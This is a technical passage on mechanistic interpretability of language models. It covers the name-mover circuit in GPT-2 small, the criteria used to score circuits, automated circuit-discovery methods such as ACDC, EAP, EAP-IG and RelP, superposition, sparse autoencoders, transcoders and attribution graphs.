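Wang and colleagues found the heads in the opposite order, starting from the logits. At each step they used path patching, taking the replacement activations from prompts with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". These prompts have no repeated name and no single right answer. If a connection matters for the task, patching it should lower the logit difference.

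The researchers first patched the direct path from each head at the word "to" to the logits. The logit difference dropped sharply for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which are called name movers. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.) On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed the stream at each name through a head's output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These heads attend to the same name but lower its score, perhaps because this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

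Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". They patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries, and four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) caused a significant drop. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These results are the evidence for S-inhibition and for query composition.

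The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but they also pass on the position of the first, so another part of the model must have brought that information to the second "John". Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads that act at that token. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate token heads, which attend to the first "John". The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after it, "went", as an induction head would. Patching the paths into the induction heads' keys at "went" then identified two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. The circuit repeats the "Mr Dursley" mechanism, but uses its output to mark a position rather than to predict the next word. The duplicate token and induction groups also include three heads with less distinct attention patterns, because these heads affect the S-inhibition heads' keys.

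The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where it first occurred. To separate the two, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the name, the position or both pointed the wrong way. The results fit a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, unrelated or reversed. With only the position signal reversed, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so "John" became the model's more likely answer. The position signal has a larger effect than the name signal. The position signal appears to encode the distance between the two "John"s, because taking it from prompts with a longer opening made almost no difference.

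Wang and colleagues did not establish how the duplicate token heads copy a position, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left every MLP block running in all their tests of the circuit. Removing the first block reverses the model's preference. Removing any one of the later blocks does little harm, but removing all of them together gives a logit difference of −1.1. The 26-head circuit describes how information moves between positions, but not the further work that the MLP blocks do.

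### Backup heads

To check that they had found all the name movers, the researchers removed the three they knew of. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other late heads contributed more, an example of the self-repair that later work studied in general, and the two negative heads opposed the answer less strongly.

Wang and colleagues added eight of the compensating heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They took heads outside the other groups whose effect after the removal exceeded 2 percent, a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. The rest are more varied, and some attend to "John" at least as much as to "Mary". The backup heads contribute little to the answer in the intact model, so a search that only patched the intact model would have missed most of them.

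### Scoring the circuit

The backup heads show why it is not enough for a circuit to perform the task. Wang and colleagues therefore define three criteria. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. To run $C$ alone, they mean-ablate every head outside it, using averages from the prompts with three names. $F(C)$ is the resulting average logit difference.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

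$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, a gap of 13 percent. This is where the often-quoted figure of 87 percent recovery comes from. The circuit's heads, counted at the positions where they act, make up 1.1 percent of the model's head-position pairs.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this gap should be small:

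$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The earlier toy example with a score of $4 \cdot \max(a, b)$ shows what this adds. A circuit that contains only $a$ is perfectly faithful, because $a$ alone gives the full 4. But if $K$ is $a$, removing it leaves the circuit with 0 while the model still scores 4 through $b$, and this gap of 4 shows that the circuit is missing $b$.

Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter. For each one, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which this difference is large:

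$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because parts can be redundant. In the toy example, removing $a$ from a circuit with both parts changes nothing unless $b$ is also removed. In GPT-2 small, the circuit scores 0.92 with head 7.9 as its only S-inhibition head and 0.24 without it, a difference equal to 19 percent of the model's score. Every head produced a difference of more than 1 percent, though some only barely.

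The circuit was weakest on completeness. It has far too many subsets to test them all, so the researchers tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A search that added heads to $K$ one at a time, choosing those that widened the gap most, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not identify what the circuit was missing. They also tried a simpler circuit with about half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but even random subsets showed that it was incomplete.

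Later studies use the same names for somewhat different quantities. Arora and colleagues, for example, measure a circuit's behaviour with a metric $m$, and write $\varnothing$ for the model with every part ablated and $\overline{C}$ for everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

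A perfect circuit now scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. This version of completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit itself is ablated. It corresponds to the single case of the earlier test where $K$ is the whole circuit, so it takes much less compute but would not reveal the sets that the search found.

### The model's mistakes

All three scores average over many prompts, and GPT-2 small gets nearly all of them right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked separately at the prompts the model gets wrong. On 26,000 new prompts, the published circuit chose the same name as the model 99.3 percent of the time when the model was right. The model made 225 errors, and the circuit reproduced only 14.2 percent of them, giving the right answer in the rest.

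Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the missing errors by searching for heads to restore at particular positions. With 63 additions, agreement on errors rose to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell to 98.9 percent. Random additions of the same kind gave between 17 and 41 percent agreement on errors. For 137 newly reproduced errors, the researchers then tested the effect of the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". When they replaced the information that the added heads read from this word with information from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 cases. Much of this effect passed through the S-inhibition heads. The word for the gift therefore affects which name the circuit predicts, although it plays no part in the three-step procedure.

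### A second "Mary"

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about the person who should receive the gift, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives it. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the extra length did not explain the errors. The circuit had allowed the researchers to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, though they acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without it.

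The prediction was only partly right. When both names were repeated, the model still usually answered "Mary", even though discarding every repeated name would have left it with no name to choose. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the published circuit on similar prompts in which "Mary" appeared two or three times. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

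| Times "Mary" appears | Model | Published circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model did worse on the task with each extra "Mary", but the isolated circuit did not. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers isolate it, which is to ablate everything outside it. In the published circuit, the duplicate token heads receive input only from the second "John", because no other name is repeated in the original prompts. The ablation therefore removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated, and the S-inhibition heads have only "John", the wrong answer, to suppress. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", whereas in the isolated circuit it attends much more strongly to "John".

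Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and no others of comparable importance, but the connections had changed. Adding ten connections from the second "Mary" to the original 110 brought the circuit's logit difference down to 1.62, or 77 percent of the model's. With three "Mary"s, 20 extra connections gave 79 percent. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is a fair description of the heads, but without the extra connections, the published circuit was misleading about how the model would behave on a sentence only three words longer.

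In the original prompts, "John" is always both the giver and the only repeated name, so the rules "avoid the repeated name" and "avoid the giver" predict the same answer. The translation neuron was ambiguous between "doctor" and "male" in the same way. Adding a second "Mary" makes the two rules predict different results, and neither prediction is right. The model does worse, which the giver rule does not predict, but it still prefers "Mary" about 89 percent of the time, which the repetition rule does not explain. More prompts from the original templates would not have revealed this.

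### Other wordings

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analysed the same task in terms of features and largely agreed with the account based on heads. However, it reported subtle differences between prompts that begin "When Mary and John" and those that begin "When John and Mary". Both orders occur in the original templates, and Wang and colleagues had pooled them.

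In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one for each order of the names. Name mover head 9.9 appears in both but receives very different signals. When the right name comes second, several earlier heads mark it with a signal, described as "second item in a parallel pair", which 9.9 uses to find it. When the right name comes first, that signal cannot identify it, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive at best, but the clusters do not depend on them. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the clusters followed the wording of the template more than the order of the names.

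Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the prompts further. Their variants included a third person, a passive sentence ("John was given drink by") and letters in place of names ("Person X"). They used an automated method to find a circuit for each variant, then tested each circuit on a related variant. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of variants, and in neither direction for the other pair. Across GPT-2 small and two larger models, circuits transferred both ways for 3 of 21 pairs. Some of GPT-2 small's failures may reflect its weakness at the task, since it answered only 61 percent of the three-person prompts correctly.

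These failures are compatible with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the model reuses every head. Rai and colleagues' circuits consist of connections, so two circuits can share the same heads but connect them differently. Even a shared connection may carry different information, as happens with the signals into head 9.9. An explanation built on one template can therefore correctly identify which heads take part in another sentence but be wrong about what those heads receive and which rule they follow.

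## Automatic search for circuits

Wang and colleagues chose their patching experiments in GPT-2 small by hand, using each result to decide what to patch next. A computer could patch everything instead, but the number of forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) soon becomes impractical. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks. Testing each edge on 100 pairs of prompts takes over 3 million forward passes. Smaller units require many more tests, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B.

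### Pruning one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide what counts as a node, and then patch repeatedly to remove as much of the model as they can. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching. It measures the KL divergence $D$ between the next-token probabilities of the full model $M$ and those of a shrinking circuit $H$. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

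1. Let $H$ be the whole graph, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Start at the output node and consider each edge that enters it.
3. Remove the edge provisionally, by replacing what it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. If $D(M \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move back to the next node and repeat until reaching the input.

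Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that people had already analysed by hand. In one of them, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the known circuit, and they included all five of its component types.

Other results depended more on ACDC's settings. On the task with Mary and John, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds, which keep more edges. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were known. ACDC did badly on both when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation.

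The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect which circuit it finds. In the earlier toy example with a score of $4 \cdot \max(a, b)$, removing $a$ first doesn't lower the score, so ACDC discards $a$ and then has to keep $b$. In the opposite order, it would keep $a$ and discard $b$. Either circuit reproduces the score but omits the backup.

### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC still needs about one forward pass per edge. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, avoids this by estimating the effects. It relies on the backward pass, a calculation that developers also use in training, which gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation. The gradient is the rate at which the metric would change if the activation changed slightly. If $a$ is an activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ the same activation on the corrupted prompt and $L$ the metric, then

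$$L(a') - L(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This takes one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass, however many parts the model has.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to edges and kept those with the largest absolute scores. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), recovered the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. The estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27 percent of the variation in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. The search can still work despite such errors if the important edges rank near the top. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then ACDC to prune the rest, which did better than EAP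 alone on the documentation task.

### Where the gradient misleads

A gradient describes small changes, but patching often makes large ones. Suppose the metric is $f(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ up to 1 and is flat after that, and that patching moves $a$ from 2 to 0. The true change is $f(0) - f(2) = -1$. At $a = 2$ the gradient is 0, so attribution patching estimates the change as $-2 \times 0 = 0$, and the part appears to have no effect.

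Gradient-based estimates can miss the effect of changing an attention head's query. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to its query barely moves the weights, though a large change might redirect them completely. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B. They correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the layers that follow.

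They also found that the estimate can miss parts whose effects cancel. Suppose a part adds 1 to the metric directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of the second effect is too large by about a tenth, the estimated total falls to zero. To catch these cases, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results, which requires an extra backward pass for each layer. They then actually patch the highest-ranked parts to remove false positives.

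Another remedy is to average the gradient along the path between the two activations, a technique called integrated gradients. In the toy example the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5, and $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, the true change. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov combined this with EAP to make EAP-IG. For an edge from part $u$ to part $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial h_v}$$

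Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of those prompts, and $h_v$ is the input to $v$. They used $m = 5$. In the toy example, using five steps means taking the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which gives −0.8.

EAP-IG blends the two prompts at the model's input, so each step gives gradients for every edge at once. The scores remain estimates even with many steps, because the activations inside the model need not move in a straight line as the input does. Unlike EAP, the method can use KL divergence. EAP cannot because the unaltered model's divergence from itself on the clean prompt is zero, the lowest possible value, so every gradient there is zero.

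On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The gap was large for verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet", where EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. This task depends on the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the other methods, unlike EAP, scored highly. On the task with Mary and John, circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8 in faithfulness, whereas EAP and EAP-IG circuits both levelled off near 0.6 when the methods used logit difference.

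Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, returns to a single backward pass but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

$$(a' - a) \cdot \rho$$

To compute $\rho$, the method holds parts of the network constant at their values on the clean prompt, including the attention weights, the scale factor in normalisation and the nonlinear factor in each neuron's response. In the toy example, $f(a)$ equals $a$ times a factor that is ½ at $a = 2$. Holding the factor at ½ gives $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, again the right answer. But if patching had moved $a$ only from 2 to 1, the output would not have changed. The plain gradient would have been correct in that case, while RelP would still have given −0.5.

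RelP seems to gain more than it loses in real models. Across 100 prompts about who receives a gift, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that its scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with those from exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and RelP's rules have to be chosen separately for each model architecture.

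| Method | What multiplies the change in activation | Passes per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | nothing, the effect is measured | 1 forward per edge |
| ACDC | nothing, the effect is measured in the pruned graph | about 1 forward per edge |
| EAP | gradient on the clean prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG | gradient averaged over $m$ blended prompts | about $m$ times the cost of EAP |
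| RelP | coefficient with nonlinear factors held constant | 2 forward, 1 backward |

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a way to tell which estimates to distrust. They add a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ now standing for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

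If $L = a^2$ and $a$ moves from 2 to 0, the gradient term is −8 and the curvature term is 4. Their sum, −4, is the true change. Researchers can use the size of the second term relative to the first, here 0.5, as a reliability score. They can screen all parts with attribution patching, flag those with high scores and correct only these, which requires one more backward pass. Where a function is flat, as $\min(a, 1)$ is at 2, the curvature is also zero and a single correction adds nothing. For large changes, Zhang and Wang therefore divide the path into steps. Five steps cut the error in Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by up to 82 percent.

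They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched part. When they corrected a neuron's score using only the curve of its own response, the error exceeded 750 percent, worse than with no correction. If this holds generally, repairing one attention step, as Kramár and colleagues do, solves only part of the problem.

### A common benchmark

Early comparisons counted how much of a hand-found circuit each method recovered. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, instead measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges, one of their two scores is

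$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)| \, dk$$

The first score would be 0 if circuits of every size matched the model. The other score is higher when circuits perform the task well, so it favours parts that help over parts that hinder. The tasks are choosing the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The table gives the first score for some of the combinations. In all of them, the ablated edges take their values from a corrupted prompt.

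| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching, whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

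EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. The version that blends activations layer by layer is slower and was sometimes better. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer examples, since it is so slow. It also tests edges one at a time, which doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing many at once.

They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the names task. A score of 1 means a method ranks every true edge above all others, and 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81, plain EAP 0.73 and exact patching 0.28.

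The integral gives only a tenth of its weight to circuits with under a tenth of the edges, although those are the circuits a person might hope to read. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence of which method finds the best small circuit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries in a competition on the benchmark combined several methods or filtered out parts whose contributions were unstable. Arora and colleagues have since reported that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark, though Li and Subramani found that RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task overlap little.

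### One dataset, one circuit

All these searches start from a dataset a researcher has chosen, and most average each edge's score over the prompts in that dataset. An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on all of them, so the search can return a circuit that doesn't describe the model's computation on any single prompt.

Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks that Llama-3.1 8B handles differently, addition and object tracking. In the object-tracking task, the prompt lists which object is in which box (a key in box D, a rose in box C), and the model must name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on each task and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping 5 percent of the edges each time.

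| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's edges suggest that it is not one mechanism serving both tasks, although it looks like one when judged by faithfulness. Only 28 percent of its edges appear in both of the separate circuits, while 15 percent appear only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the object circuit.

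A dataset for a single task can hide the same problem. Rai and colleagues extended their test of transfer between wordings to four tasks and three models. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

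They propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They compute edge scores for each prompt separately, group prompts with similar scores, and run an existing search method on each group. For the seven pairs with no transfer, the groups largely separated the two variants, and in four cases the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups produced any such division in only two cases. For the other pairs, the sorted groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers had to specify the number of groups in these tests, and the sorting depends on attribution scores that may be wrong. The groups are best treated as suggestions for further experiments.

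### From a list of parts to an explanation

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that traces a circuit from a single prompt, without a dataset, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The circuit's nodes are learned features instead of attention heads. The library fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, so it can calculate exactly how much one feature directly influences another. It then removes weak nodes and edges, draws the graph, and lets users change a feature's value to check their interpretation.

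Holding the attention weights fixed often leaves out of the graph the features that determine where a head attends. In the circuit for Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention, so such a graph could omit the central step. RelP's rule for attention has the same limitation.

Users of circuit-tracer still have to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the passages that activate it most, and group features that seem to have the same function. A language model can draft the labels, but researchers have not settled how to judge whether a label is right. Conmy and colleagues likewise leave the researcher to work out what each part does after ACDC has found it.

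A perfect search of GPT-2 small would return the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, with accurate scores, but it would not show whether those edges carry the name "John" or the position where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues determined this using prompts in which the two signals conflicted, which they could design only because they already had both hypotheses.

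## The unit of analysis: attention heads, neurons, learned features or weights

An attention head is a large unit, and an edge into it can carry information about a name, a position or both. An MLP block is even larger, and Wang and colleagues left all twelve MLP blocks in GPT-2 small running without explaining them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that such components play many unrelated roles across a model's inputs. A circuit made of them therefore leaves much of the computation hidden inside its nodes. To get smaller units, researchers have tried single neurons, features learned by a second network, and pieces of the weight matrices. In late 2026 they still disagreed about which to use.

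### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious choice because each outputs a single number, but many seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

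Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a model can store three features there by pointing them 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_i \cdot d_j = -\tfrac12 \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

If only the first feature is active, the activation is $d_1$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, which still identify both features but at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel, and the activation no longer shows which features are active.

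Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Language suits it because any one passage mentions very few of the things a model has learned to represent. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, and small networks learn such arrangements without being designed to when each feature is rare in their training data. Superposition makes the coordinates hard to interpret one by one. In the example, the first coordinate changes with all three features, so it would look incoherent to an analyst even though the features are distinct.

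### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the hidden features from a model's activations. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $f$ lists the strengths of the features, $g$ typically sets negative values to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The list is much longer than $x$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to minimise something like

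$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers then give each feature a label.

An SAE for the two-dimensional example might use $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ as both its encoder and its decoder directions, with no offsets. It would reconstruct $d_1$ exactly, but given $d_1 + d_2$, it would assign $d_1$ and $d_2$ strengths of ½ each and reconstruct the vector at half its length. Reconstruction errors also mattered a great deal in real models. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer made a language model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, largely agreed. A circuit of SAE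 features needs SAEs at several layers, which can make the model's predictions even worse.

The dictionary can also divide concepts awkwardly, and Arora and colleagues list two such problems. In splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones. In absorption, a general feature stops firing where a specific one covers the same case, so a feature for US states might not fire on "Texas".

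SAEs also rest on the assumption that a concept is a direction, that its strength is the distance along that direction, and that concepts combine by addition. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that later layers can respond to the same direction quite differently as its strength changes, and feature labels usually don't describe this. However, Hewitt looked for vectors with these properties, so the results do not show that a model's ordinary concepts behave this way.

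### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model. It does not describe how an MLP block turns incoming features into outgoing ones, because any incoming feature may affect thousands of neurons and, through them, every outgoing feature. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict the block's output from its input $x$. Training minimises $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's prediction, plus a penalty on active features. Researchers can then study the transcoder's sparse features in place of the neurons.

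Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ as the stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

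JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. If blocks in five successive layers strengthen the same concept, five separate transcoders may need a chain of five features to describe this, while a CLT can use one. The training objective is

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\, a^\ell_i\big)$$

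where $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output, $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ collects everything that feature $i$ writes, and $c$ is a constant. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so the second term roughly counts the active features and does not keep growing with their strength. The researchers trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position.

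### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how these features influence one another on one prompt. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues start with a replacement model, a copy of the original that uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output. The replacement model is not very accurate. The largest version for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original half the time when tested on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

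They therefore adjust the replacement model to fit the prompt they want to explain. They run the original model, record its attention weights and normalisation factors, and hold these fixed. Then, at every layer and position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one. These corrections make the adjusted model's output exactly match the original's for that prompt, but it may still compute that output by a different mechanism. The researchers compare it to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which is exact at one point but can be inaccurate elsewhere.

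With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is linear. If $a_s$ is the activation of a source feature $s$, its edge to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well the output of $s$, after the fixed attention heads have carried it along, matches what $t$ reads. The sum $h_t$ is the target's value before its threshold is applied. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature contributes 0.7, and the correction for missing MLP output contributes −0.2. Then $h_t$ is 2.5, and the "Texas" feature fires at 2.5 if its threshold is lower.

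The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the corrections (called error nodes). An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so it can show that something unexplained helped to activate "Texas", but not where that influence came from.

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses 20 percent of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. The diagrams in published papers therefore show groups of similar features.

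Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model by pushing the activations along a feature's direction and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found the results broadly consistent with their graphs, with some deviations.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In a 2025 companion study, Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, including on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for that prompt, features for "Dallas" activate a group of features related to Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the two groups raise the score of "Austin", partly through features that promote that word.

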